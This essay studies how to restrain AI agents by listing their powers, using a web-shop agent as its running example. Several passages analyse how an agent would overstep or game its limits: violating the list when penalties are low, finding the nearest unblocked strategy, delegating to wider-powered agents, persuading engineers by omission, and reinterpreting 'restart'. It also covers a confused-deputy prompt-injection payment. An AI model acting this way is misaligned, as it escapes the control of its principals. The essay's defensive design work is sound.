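The claim that more resources are better depends heavily on how much room for improvement the goal leaves. Let B be the value of achieving a goal, p(r) the chance of achieving it with r units of some resource, and c the cost of one more unit. Another unit is worth getting if

B × (p(r + 1) − p(r)) > c

Since p(r) can't exceed 1, any number of further units can add at most B × (1 − p(r)).

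Suppose keeping the web shop up through a busy evening is worth £10,000, and eight servers give a 99% chance of doing so. Any further servers can add at most £100 in total. A ninth server that raises the chance to 99.5% is worth £50, and a tenth that raises it to 99.75% is worth £25. At £30 per server, the agent should rent the ninth and stop.

The calculation would be different if the company had told the agent to increase sales as much as possible. Even after every page loads, the agent could still spend money on advertising, new products or lower prices, and use the profits to do more of the same. Returns may diminish, but the goal itself never gives the agent a reason to stop.

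A limit on the goal helps only if the agent also counts costs or settles for a result that is good enough. If the agent maximises the chance of staying up and servers cost it nothing, even the hundredth server is worth having, because it makes failure slightly less likely. A nearly satisfied agent may also want different resources from an ambitious one. Like the easy-to-please agent in Tarsney's example, it mainly wants protection against a few bad outcomes, so it might prefer spare machines and an account with a second provider to a larger business.

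The length of the goal also matters. The milk errand is over in half an hour, so there is little time for an investment to pay off. "Keep the service up" has no end date, so a credit line the agent arranges this week could still be useful next year.

A goal can also have a limit too distant to have much effect. The user in Kolt's example wanted to turn $100,000 into $1 million. An agent with that goal could in principle stop at $1 million, but until it got close, it would have much the same reasons to seek money as an agent with no limit.

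## What a list of powers changes in the argument

A company that doesn't want its agent to acquire resources can list the agent's powers instead of changing its goal. The list might make the agent less able or less inclined to acquire resources. The difference matters because an agent that is unable but still inclined will use any gap in the list. The list may also unintentionally give the agent a reason to get the list expanded.

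These effects concern different premises of the argument for resource acquisition. The agent's ability to acquire resources falls under the fourth premise, that it sees the advantage of more resources and can act on it. Its inclination to acquire them depends on the first premise, that it tries to get the best outcome it can, and on the fifth, that nothing outweighs the gain. The pressure to enlarge the list arises because the whole argument also applies to permissions, which, like money, are useful for many different goals.

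### What the list leaves out

In the earlier counting example, an agent could go left to a single outcome, w, or right to a choice between x, y and z, and going right was best with probability 3/4. If a list of powers removes y and z, each side leads to one outcome and the probability falls to 1/2. If it removes only z, the probability falls to 2/3. If it leaves all four outcomes available, the probability stays at 3/4, however many other things the list forbids.

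A list can even raise the probability. If it removes w and keeps the other three, the agent always goes right. The web shop would have this problem if somebody listed adding servers but forgot to list restarting them. Adding a server might then be the best remaining fix for a stuck one.

How much a list restrains an agent depends on what it omits, and its length is a poor guide to that. The shop's list of five operations omits nearly every way of getting money, accounts or passwords, but an equally short list that included "spend money" or "run code" might omit very little.

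Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI* (2017), suggests that a system with a limited task may need only limited powers, but warns that cognitive abilities don't separate cleanly. A general AI has no "thinking about cars" module that its designers could make weaker than its "thinking about planes" module. General-purpose tools have the same problem. Nobody can grant an agent only the part of a command line that is useful for maintenance.

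A tight list reduces the agent's reason to acquire resources in one indirect way. If no entry lets the agent spend money, having £10,000 wouldn't help it keep the shop running, so the premise that more resources make more outcomes achievable fails for money. But this holds only while the agent has no way around the list. An agent that expects to find a way around it, or expects the company to add a spending power next month, could already have a use for the money.

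### Working, asking and breaking the list

Suppose the shop's agent has an 80% chance of keeping the service up over a busy weekend with its current servers, and a 95% chance if it first buys more. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and for now nothing else affects the agent's choice. With an open-ended grant, it buys the servers because doing so raises the expected value from 0.80 to 0.95.

Now suppose the agent may only work with what it has or ask for wider powers. The company says yes half the time, and asking costs 0.02 in lost time. If the company says no, the agent goes back to work. The expected value of asking is

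½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.855

which still beats working. The company doesn't have to be this generous, either. If q is the chance of a yes, asking is worthwhile whenever 0.15 × q is more than 0.02, which means any q above about 13%.

The agent may also be able to violate the list and buy the servers anyway, at an expected penalty of c. If it can only work or violate the list, it violates the list when c is below 0.15. If it can also ask, it could ask first and buy the servers even if refused.

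| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Works with its present servers | 0.80 |
| Asks, and accepts a refusal | 0.855 |
| Buys without asking | 0.95 − c |
| Asks, and buys anyway after a refusal | 0.93 − c/2 |

When c is below 0.04, the agent doesn't ask. When c is between 0.04 and 0.15, it asks but ignores a refusal. It accepts a refusal only when c is above 0.15. This assumes that the penalty is the same after a refusal, though a company that has just said no might watch more closely. An engineer who has always said yes can't tell whether an agent that asks would respect a refusal, because agents in the middle range ask too.

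The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. If the company catches one violation in ten, the penalty has to be worse than 1.5 on this scale. Failing the whole task is a loss of only 1 for the agent, so the penalty would have to be worse for it than the shop going down for the weekend.

### Where a penalty would come from

It is hard to find something that an AI agent would strongly mind losing. Kolt points out that AI agents don't by default value money or personal freedom, so it's unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter them. Designers could give an agent such values, but this would create the kind of motive that the list of powers was supposed to restrain. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

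Taking permissions away is the most natural penalty for a violation, since an agent with almost any goal would have some use for them. But the threat of losing them also gives the agent a reason to hide its violations.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated each report against it as more conflict rather than as a penalty. For this agent, c was around zero, or perhaps negative. The case is extreme, since few companies would give an agent such a profile, but it shows that the size of a penalty depends on what the agent is trying to do.

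Stating a penalty can also make an agent less likely to comply. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* A regulation required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions only stated the requirement, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34% of the time.

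In a test by Okamoto and colleagues, the fine for breaking a legal requirement equaled the saving and an audit was unlikely, so an agent that only calculated its expected gain would break the rule. Some models seem to have started making this calculation once the instructions included the numbers, but five of the twelve, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, still complied every time. The test involved a legal requirement rather than a list of powers, but it suggests that an agent can either weigh the penalty for breaking a rule against the gain or treat the rule as settling the matter.

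### Imposed and accepted lists

Legal philosophers draw a similar distinction. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who wants to know the law only to predict what the courts will do to him. H. L. A. Hart later objected that this leaves out people who take what he called the internal point of view. They accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct, and would think themselves at fault for breaking it even if nobody noticed. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) discusses the contrast as part of its theoretical case for designing AI agents to follow the law, and *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) also applies it to AI agents.

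A principal enforces an imposed list on a goal-seeking agent from outside, through penalties or software that blocks unlisted acts. The agent still pursues whatever serves its goal best, and the list is an obstacle, like a slow database. An agent treats an accepted list as settling what it may do. Only acceptance changes the first premise, because the agent then seeks the best outcome available through permitted acts rather than the best outcome it can get.

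Software that blocks unlisted acts can make an imposed list very effective, since the agent then can't buy servers whatever the value of c. But the agent would still gain from getting past the software, and a more capable agent may find a way. An accepted list doesn't have this weakness, but the company can't easily check that the agent has accepted it, since an agent that follows the list because c is high behaves the same way until c falls.

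Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, offers a mathematical model of something close to acceptance. Let v(a) be the expected value of an act and d(a) the expected seriousness of the rule-breaking it involves. An agent facing ordinary penalties maximises v(a) − d(a), so a large enough gain can pay for any violation. Barrington's agent compares d(a) first and uses v(a) only to break ties. (Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.)

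An agent that gives its list this kind of absolute priority works with the servers it has, even if buying more would raise its chance of success from 1% to 99%. It may still page an engineer to ask, because paging is on the list and 0.855 is still more than 0.80.

Absolute rules have a well-known problem with risk. Suppose restarting a server has a tiny chance of triggering an automatic purchase of new machines. The agent can hardly do anything if the rule forbids any risk of an unlisted purchase, but it may take a 99% risk if the rule forbids only violations that are certain. Barrington proposes rounding the expected seriousness to the nearest step on a scale. Small risks then round to zero, and the agent chooses between them on ordinary considerations of value. This seems sensible, but someone has to choose the size of the steps, and within a step the agent goes back to weighing gains.

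Another worry is that capable agents would learn to drop absolute rules. Some writers argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected value can be led through a series of choices that leaves it worse off, so its environment will push it towards maximising. Barrington answers that an agent with a duty sometimes deliberately accepts a worse outcome, so ending up worse off isn't a failure by its own standards. He adds that training could punish the forbidden act itself. If a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient, the trainers would punish the agent for prescribing it even when the patient recovers, so the agent never learns to expect a reward for breaking the rule.

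That reply is persuasive if the trainers recognise every violation. If they miss one kind, such as purchases that pass through another department's budget, the agent may learn that those purchases are fine.

Ideally, perhaps, an agent with an accepted list of powers wouldn't work out what it could gain by going beyond it. Yudkowsky describes limiting an AI's powers as not running the search, rather than making sure the search returns the right answer. An agent that plans a purchase outside its list in detail and stops only at the last step has more opportunities to talk itself into an exception.

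The agent should accept whatever list of powers is in force, because an agent committed to its present five entries might resist a sensible amendment. A grant of authority is the principal's own text, and the principal should be able to change it. Laws are different because they protect other people from the principal. *Law-Following AI 1* describes an AI designed to comply rigorously with a set of human rules, and motivated to obey them whether or not its principal wants it to, which makes sense for laws. An agent that accepts whatever list is in force can still gain from influencing what that list will be.

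### Pressure to enlarge the grant

In one respect, there is a stronger reason to expect agents to seek wider permissions than to expect them to seek money. Tarsney's results apply most directly when one position offers everything another does and more. Having more money rarely meets that condition, but adding an entry to a list of permissions comes unusually close, because the agent can ignore the new entry and carry on as before. The agent may therefore accept some risk of losing time or annoying an engineer to get a new permission.

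Yudkowsky expects that the incentive to become more effective will turn up "in all sorts of places", and that designers would therefore have to counter it throughout the system. The shop's agent could ask for more servers, a higher spending limit, longer-lasting passwords or fewer approvals, each of which would make its job a little easier.

Asking can be useful to the company, which would want to know if more servers really do raise the chance of success from 80% to 95%. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) prove that, under certain conditions on both sides' incentives, an agent's gain from acting more autonomously can't leave the human worse off. Those conditions don't hold if the shop's agent counts only uptime. Suppose the extra servers cost the company the equivalent of 0.20 on the same scale. Buying them would then be a gain of 0.15 for the agent and a net loss of 0.05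 for the company, and the agent would still ask.

Repetition makes this worse. If each request has an even chance of approval and the answers are independent, an agent that asks on five evenings has a 31/32 (about 97%) chance of at least one yes. Real engineers answer more consistently than this assumes, but they also get tired of being asked. If that one yes adds a permanent entry to the list, a company that refuses most requests still ends up with a long list. A company can avoid much of this by answering "yes, for tonight", which solves the immediate problem without lengthening the list.

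An agent with no way to ask for wider powers would have less opportunity to press for them. But if its list of powers were too short, it would keep working at 80% effectiveness without anyone learning that the list needed more.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

An agent that accepts a list of powers can still look for the most useful act the list allows. Barrington acknowledges that his agents "will be motivated to find loopholes in their duties".

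Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page largely by Yudkowsky, describes the general problem. If an agent thinks X is the best thing to do and its programmers add a penalty meant to cover X, the agent may next choose the most similar act that the penalty doesn't cover. In the page's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise giving people any psychoactive drug, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs. When they cover machines, it plans to pay people to do it. When they cover that too, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

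Arbital gives three conditions for the problem. The agent must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that blocking one answer leads it to a similar one. The setting must be too rich for anyone to describe all the nearby alternatives. The programmers must be unable to state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre works because no other square is almost the centre.

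Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the page's discussion that people are unlikely to build a system that maximises something while ruling out a few bad solutions, because such a design "looks totally doomed". He may be right about designing an AI from scratch. But a company that tells its agent to look after the shop and stay out of the billing system has given it an instruction of this form.

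Arbital concludes that AI systems should operate inside a set of approved strategies, rather than in the space of all conceivable strategies minus some forbidden ones. The main advantage appears when the agent becomes more capable. Suppose its set of available actions grows from A to A′. The new acts that each grant lets in are

enumerated grant: (A′ \ A) ∩ L

open-ended grant: the useful part of (A′ \ A) \ F

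An open-ended grant permits every new technique until someone thinks to forbid it, while an enumerated grant permits a new technique only if it falls under an existing entry. A narrow entry such as "restart a server" will rarely cover new techniques, but a broad one such as "run code" will cover them constantly.

A list therefore makes the search much smaller but doesn't end it. The web shop's limit of two servers doesn't restrict their size, so two machines with four times the capacity would do the job of eight. This may be harmless or even clever, but it defeats the purpose if the company set the limit to control costs.

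Small permitted acts can also add up. A separate check of each night would miss an agent that adds two servers every night. Barrington notices the same problem with risk. If an agent may take any risk of up to 1%, it can split one forbidden act into a hundred acts that each carry a 1% risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of causing the harm at least once is about 63%. He suggests that the agent become stricter as it uses up its allowance. The remedy for servers is simpler, because the company can limit how many the agent holds at any time rather than how many it adds.

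An agent can get around a list that covers only its own acts by delegating. Suppose the shop's agent can send messages to a purchasing agent with its own list, L₂, and the purchasing agent does whatever colleagues ask. Together they can do anything in L ∪ L₂, so the shop's agent can get its servers without either agent exceeding its own powers. The same problem would arise if the company gave the agent short-lived helpers with wider powers than the agent has.

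Persuasion is harder to rule out, because the company wants the agent to report problems. "Page an engineer" permits an alarming message as well as an accurate one. In the example above, raising the chance of a yes from 50% to 90% raises the value of asking from 0.855 to 0.915. The agent could do this without lying, by mentioning the failed orders and leaving out the price of the servers. Its case would be even stronger if it let the shop become slow before paging.

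### Whether the problem moves into interpretation

In several of these cases the agent complies with the words of its list, but it could go further and reinterpret a word. Some hosting companies let customers change a machine's size while it is switched off, so an agent allowed to "restart a server" might switch it off, make it much larger, switch it back on, and call the whole operation a restart. Even an agent that sincerely accepts its list has to decide whether "restart" includes this.

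A model can understand what its principal intends and still exploit a loophole in the instruction. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, although when asked separately what the user wanted, it always recognised that the user wanted more than one. Other models, including the Qwen family, tended to give away more. All of these models are old now, so the figures are weak evidence about how current agents behave.

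An agent can read a rule too broadly even when it isn't trying to exploit it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby, but earlier passengers had said that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. The model decided to lock the couple in the lift for their own safety. It inferred a power to detain people from a duty to protect them, somewhat as Canadian courts inferred police powers from police duties.

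He and colleagues then tested interpretation more systematically by asking five open models whether replies in real conversations complied with 56 rules, adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. All five leaned towards broad readings on average. Their judgments fitted least well with restrictive approaches such as the "omitted case" canon, a principle of legal interpretation that a reader should add nothing to what the text provides.

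That canon is very close to the default rule of an enumerated grant, so the result is slightly worrying for anyone who relies on an agent to interpret its own list of powers. An agent that reads its powers broadly becomes less cautious, which is the opposite of what happens when it reads a prohibition broadly. However, the experiment mostly used standards of good conduct for a chatbot, and models may read a list of permissions more strictly.

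Instructions about how to read a rule helped somewhat. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no such instructions. A company could similarly tell its agent to read each entry narrowly and treat doubtful cases as unlisted. The agent would still have to judge which cases are doubtful, but that is an easier question, and if the agent is too cautious, it only pages an engineer unnecessarily.

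Rule-following agents therefore move much of the problem into interpretation, but how much depends on the entries in the list. More than 85% of the conversations produced some disagreement among models about whether a reply showed a desire "solely for humanity's benefit". Models would probably disagree much less often about whether an agent had restarted a server. Ordinary software can often check an entry like that, so the agent's interpretation hardly matters. An entry such as "carry out routine maintenance" leaves the agent to decide what is routine, and an agent that would like more servers may well decide that buying them counts as routine maintenance.

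## How listed powers are designed into AI agents

Alignment researchers have mostly tried to restrain powerful AI systems by giving them smaller tasks, while security engineers have tried to limit what software can access. Neither approach relies entirely on the agent to interpret its instructions correctly. For decades, ambulance services have limited both the tasks and the access of their staff.

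### Orders instead of a standing goal

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, written largely by Yudkowsky, describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. This AGI only follows human orders, and each order must be limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. "Paint this car pink" qualifies if the system paints the car and stops, but not if it keeps looking for ways to increase the probability that the car is pink.

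Bostrom calls a system of this kind a genie. He contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own and so has the purest form of open-ended grant. A genie can ask its user questions before and during a task, and its designers can try to give it only as much power as the task requires. They also have less to explain to it, since describing how to cure cancer without harming patients would be hard, but probably easier than describing everything people value. Arbital suggests that building a genie instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

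This proposal limits the goal u rather than the list of powers L. If the web shop tells its agent to "keep the service up until midnight", the agent has little reason to arrange a credit line for next year. But it could still open an account with a second hosting provider at nine o'clock, because the instruction doesn't restrict how it keeps the service up. To prevent that, the shop would also need a list of powers.

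One objection to genies is moral hazard. Because a genie does what its users ask, they can abuse it with each new order, whereas people are tempted to abuse a sovereign mainly while they are building it. A list of powers has a similar weakness, since it protects the principal from the agent but doesn't protect anyone else from the principal.

A critic in the discussion of Arbital's proposal argues that a genie needs a person to make every medium-term or long-term decision. That person may have to consult other AI systems, which need human decisions of their own, so the effort could grow exponentially. If each decision requires three others, for example, there are 81 decisions four levels down.

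The critic proposes a modified genie that predicts a person's answer whenever the original would have asked for it. The modified genie acts on that prediction and consults the person only occasionally. The critic argues that this version fails catastrophically only if its predictions are wrong or the original genie would have failed too. It doesn't take a subtle understanding of human values to predict that users won't give orders that lead to their own deaths. A defender of the original genie replies that a powerful system may find a proposal that people would approve by mistake. The system would then predict their approval correctly and could still cause a disaster.

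An agent that predicts what its principal would approve in effect moves back towards an open-ended grant, because its powers depend on its own judgment. That seems reasonable for acts that are easy to undo, such as renting a server for an hour. It is much riskier for borrowing money or obtaining passwords, where a wrong guess could give the agent more power.

### Many services instead of one agent

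*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people can get the benefits of general intelligence without a general agent. Under its alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, many systems would each perform a task, and some would develop new services. Together they could cover whatever work people wanted done.

Language translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translation service could become far better than any human translator and draw on extensive knowledge about the world, while its task remained translating text. Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals would lead to the same instrumental goals, but not that all goals would. He thinks systems with bounded goals could provide comprehensive services. He also argues that a demanding job such as engineering design breaks down into separate tasks that don't require an agent.

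The web shop could divide its agent's work this way. One service would forecast traffic, another would compare server prices, and an engineer would decide what to rent. The forecasting service wouldn't need a credit line, since it can't buy anything.

Drexler acknowledges that his model mitigates the problem of controlling general agents but doesn't solve it. For instance, people could use the services to build a dangerous agent. He also thinks the conditions under which a collection of services would avoid behaving like an agent need more study. He expects instrumental goals to appear in systems without anything like a will, as "tropisms" like that of plants growing towards light. If a company repeatedly gave more computing power to whichever services improved most when they got it, its services would accumulate resources without any of them having that goal.

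Much of the industry has instead connected general-purpose models to large collections of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for one standard, the Model Context Protocol. An agent that chooses among such tools isn't limited to one narrow task, even if each tool is. A closer comparison may be a person with general abilities and a short list of permitted actions.

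### What an ambulance crew may do

An emergency medical technician (EMT) in the United States is licensed to perform specific interventions in specific situations on behalf of a doctor called the medical director, but not to practise medicine. These interventions make up the EMT's scope of practice, and EMTs learn to tell quickly whether an intervention falls within it. Paramedics have more training and a larger scope.

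Each intervention has indications, which are signs that call for it, and many also have contraindications, which rule it out. In Alameda County, California, a patient who is unresponsive, isn't breathing and has no detectable pulse meets the indications for cardiopulmonary resuscitation. A valid do-not-resuscitate order, presented by a relative, is a contraindication. The EMT should act only if every indication is present and every contraindication is absent. In a situation s, the permitted set is therefore

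P(s) = {a in A ∩ L : every indication for a holds in s, and no contraindication does}

The web shop's bare list allowed the agent to restart a healthy server at the busiest hour. Adding indications, the conditions that justify each act, fixes this weakness. Whoever writes the list decides in advance when each act is worthwhile, so the agent relies less on a goal to choose among its powers. EMTs, for example, are given indications for each treatment, not a general instruction to maximise each patient's expected years of healthy life.

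Other people do most of that reasoning beforehand. Medical authorities write standing orders, which EMTs can follow without calling anyone. Alameda County's 2024 treatment protocols run to 186 pages. A new treatment has to go through ethics review, a clinical trial and regulatory approval before medical directors add it to their protocols, so EMTs don't devise treatments during a call. This is similar to Yudkowsky's idea that a limited AI shouldn't run certain searches at all.

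The protocols can't cover every emergency, even in 186 pages, so they direct EMTs to call for instructions in some situations. The director can then order an intervention that the EMT couldn't have chosen alone. If nobody answers, the EMT does only what the standing orders permit. An AI agent needs a similar rule, or it might treat an engineer's silence as consent.

EMTs also write a report on each patient. Supervisors and courts can use the reports to check what an individual EMT did, and the combined data can show which protocols need to change.

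People have reasons to stay within their scope that an AI agent lacks. A lifeguard who has learned from a friend how to insert a breathing tube is still unlikely to try it at work, partly because legal protection may cover only acts within the job's scope, and partly because the pool doesn't stock the tubes. Legal risk is hard to reproduce for software, but a principal can easily withhold a tool from an agent. In the notation used earlier, withholding a tool reduces A rather than L.

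The model works less well when the agent knows much more than the director. A superintelligent system might know how to cure every patient and make them young again, and might ask to try treatments whose side effects reach everyone else. If the director can't evaluate a request, their approval provides little control, especially if the agent also chooses how to describe the options.

The people who approve a drug don't have to be able to invent it, because they can see how patients respond in a clinical trial. A company could similarly test an agent's proposed new operation on a copy of its web shop, without following all of the agent's reasoning. This works when a small test reveals the harm before it spreads, but it doesn't help much if the harm takes years to appear or the agent behaves differently during the test.

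### Offices with fixed duties

Long before AI agents, governments used limited powers to organise large numbers of people. In *Bureaucracy*, the sociologist Max Weber (1921) described modern officials as having fixed duties and authority "strictly delimited by rules". He contrasted them with the trustees and court servants of earlier rulers, whose commissions were loosely defined for each case and came close to open-ended grants.

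Weber also noted that modern administration separates public money and equipment from an official's private property. This suggests that passwords, budgets and servers should belong to an AI agent's role and not to the agent that fills it. An agent that loses the role then also loses the resources, so accumulating them is less useful to it.

An organisation could go further and treat its AI agents as officials, each trained for one position and promoted to a larger one only by a higher authority. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes Weber's account of bureaucracy as an ideal type, which Weber meant as a standard of comparison, not as advice on how to run an organisation.

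Real officials find ways around their limits. Managers improve their own department's results at the expense of the organisation, and Robert Moses gained enormous influence over what New York City built by rising through its public offices. Fixed duties may restrain an official who holds one office reasonably well, but they do less to restrain one who accumulates several. A precise administration can also serve whoever controls it, good or bad.

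Weber observed that an office tends to continue under a new person after it has fulfilled its task. Software permissions can similarly outlast their purpose unless somebody gives them an end date.

### Least privilege and the default of denial

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles that still shape computer security. Under least privilege, a program or user should have only the access its current task needs. Under fail-safe defaults, the system denies access unless it has been explicitly allowed, as in an enumerated grant. They also wanted the system to check every attempted access, rather than only checking once at the start.

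Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that a user must follow before getting access. Like an EMT's call for instructions, it gives somebody a chance to judge whether the access is necessary.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an AI agent than to an ordinary program because an agent chooses its steps as it goes. A payroll program does much the same thing every month, so its developers can work out which files it needs. Surapani and colleagues observe that agents are valuable because they are flexible, and that this flexibility tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools and passwords at the start.

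OAuth, the usual standard for sharing access online, was designed for narrower purposes, such as letting a calendar application read someone's flight bookings without their airline password. The application receives a digital token with a scope such as "files.read". Surapani and colleagues point out that such a scope doesn't record which task the access is for, who may receive the information or when the task is finished.

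South and colleagues propose a delegation token for AI agents. The user signs the token, which identifies the user and the agent, describes the limits on the agent, and includes an expiry time or a way to check whether the user has withdrawn it. A website that receives the token can check that a real user gave this agent these powers.

South and colleagues would write an agent's limits in a structured permission language that ordinary software can read. But long policies become hard to manage, and a policy for one system may need rewriting for another. They therefore suggest adding a third category besides allowed and forbidden, in which the agent must ask a person about anything the policy doesn't mention.

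### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, develop a similar idea more formally. They call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking its delegation envelope:

D = {a in A : σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a)}

The four conditions are that the action fits the task (σ), rests on acceptable evidence (ε), uses a permitted method (π) and falls within the agent's authority (ι). The agent acts on its own inside the envelope and asks a person at its boundary. Outside it, the agent must abstain or pass the decision to someone with the necessary authority.

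Their main example is an assistant told to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. It must use the current travel policy and flight information less than 15 minutes old. It may place a hold on a fare and draft a message to the traveller on its own if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It needs approval to buy the ticket.

The formula doesn't define which actions are close to the boundary, since every action is either in D or not. Armesto and Kolb say that the assistant should ask about a fare increase close to the cap, but their sample policy lets it act alone up to $200. Somebody would have to specify a margin, perhaps by requiring the assistant to ask about any increase between $180 and $200.

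The sample policy also shows why a default matters. Its authority section lists when the assistant may act alone and when it must refer the decision to someone else. Neither list covers a domestic trip that costs $50 more and moves the traveller to another cabin. Elsewhere the policy requires approval for a change of cabin, but software that read only the authority section would need a default for such cases.

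A model is also often unsure whether the conditions hold, because it may have to judge whether a document is current or what the user meant. Armesto and Kolb therefore offer a second version, in which the probability that all four conditions hold must reach a threshold that rises with the seriousness of the action. If the conditions are independent and each has a 97% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. That might be enough to draft an email, but not to delete a database.

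A combination of actions may fall outside the envelope even if each action is inside it. A user might have permission to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, while the organisation forbids the same person from doing both for one payment. So Armesto and Kolb add a condition on the whole sequence. They haven't tested their proposed framework in experiments, so we don't yet know how well software could enforce such conditions in practice.

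### Five places to put a limit

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which least privilege can apply to an agent. The web shop's power to read logs can illustrate all of them:

- **Tool:** the agent can see a log reader but no email program.
- **Call:** the software checks whether the agent needs the logs at this point in its work.
- **Argument:** the agent can name only the shop's own servers when it asks for logs.
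- **Data:** the software removes customers' names and card numbers before the agent sees the result.
- **Sub-agent:** a helper that summarises the logs can't restart anything.

Many simple systems stop at the first level, a list of tools. An entry such as "email" lets the agent send anything to anyone, even though the list looks like an enumerated grant. Much of the useful restriction comes from the argument level, which can fix the recipient, the amount or the server.

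It also matters where the software makes these checks. Surapani and colleagues write that a check close to the model can take account of the task and the earlier steps, but the agent may be able to bypass it. A check at the bank or database is much harder to bypass, but it may have only a valid password and a request to go on. They recommend several layers of checks, and they don't count a written instruction to the model as enforcement. Training can make a model propose fewer unauthorised acts, but separate software should make the final decision. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents stay within limits that nothing enforces.

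### What an agent can pass on

If an agent delegates part of its work, the usual rule is that its helper never receives more than the agent itself holds:

L(helper) ⊆ L(agent)

If that helper has a helper of its own, the list can stay the same or shrink again. Security engineers call this shrinking attenuation. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use something. Some newer tickets let a holder add restrictions, such as a time limit or a maximum number of uses, before passing the ticket on, but not remove any.

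This prevents an agent from creating a helper with wider powers than its own. It doesn't cover an agent that already has separate powers, such as the purchasing agent that does whatever its colleagues ask. Weber's officials also had separate powers. A lower office got its authority from the rules, and a superior wasn't normally entitled to take over its work. A principal may well want this arrangement for AI agents, so that the agent coordinating a project doesn't have to hold every power the project needs.

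That arrangement risks creating what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains an attacker's text requesting a payment. The assistant passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The finance agent has valid access to the payment system, so the payment goes through.

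One solution is for the second agent to act on a request only if both lists allow it, so that the permitted set is

P = A ∩ L(requester) ∩ L(receiver)

Here A is what the receiver is able to do. The finance agent would refuse the payment because paying isn't on the assistant's list. But this rule would also block many sensible requests, since people often ask colleagues to do things they can't do themselves. The finance agent could instead treat such a request as a suggestion and pass it to a person who is allowed to approve payments.

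### Expiry and withdrawal

Permission can last too long even if nobody passes it on. Surapani and colleagues note that a token may remain valid after the task is finished, or expire halfway through. An act that was appropriate as the first step of a task may not be as the fiftieth. They would therefore have permission depend on the state of the task and the number of uses as well as the time.

Ibrahim and Li suggest checking conditions each time an agent acts. A permission might expire after ten seconds or apply only on secure hardware. An employee could let an email agent read her mailbox only while the agent is running inside the company's network.

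The principal also needs to be able to withdraw a permission early, for example because a password has been stolen, the pattern of requests is unusual, or the model or its instructions have changed. Some changes are easy to miss. If the supplier of a "calendar" tool adds the ability to send invitations, the agent can now write to strangers, and A grows, although nobody has edited the agent's list. Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring fresh approval whenever a tool changes.

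### A complete list for the web shop

The original list of five operations left several loopholes. The version below keeps the same operations but specifies where, when and how much.

| Operation | Limits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | The shop's own servers, last 30 days, with customers' details removed | None |
| Restart a server | One at a time, with no change of size | The server has failed three health checks in a row |
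| Roll back a release | Only to the previous release | Errors rose within an hour of the new release, which didn't change the database |
| Add servers | At most two extra at any time, of the standard size, from the existing provider | Traffic has been above 80% of capacity for ten minutes; each server goes back after 24 hours |
| Page an engineer | Only the engineer on duty | Any request must include its reason, its cost and the relevant log entries |

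Six general terms apply to all five operations:

- The software refuses anything that isn't in the table and records the attempt.
- The grant lasts 30 days. An engineer can end it at any time, and it stops automatically if the model or any of its tools changes.
- The agent may let a helper read the logs for up to an hour, but can't pass on any other power.
- An engineer can approve an unlisted act once, for that night only.
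- If no engineer answers, the agent carries on with the listed operations.
- The agent can't edit the list, the software that enforces it or the records.

The agent can no longer get around the limit on servers by choosing bigger machines, adding two more every night or resizing a machine during a restart. The company can also work out the largest possible bill in advance, which it could not do if it had only told the agent to "keep the service up at reasonable cost". If a server costs £30 a day and the provider charges only for time used, two extra servers can cost at most £1,800 over the 30 days.

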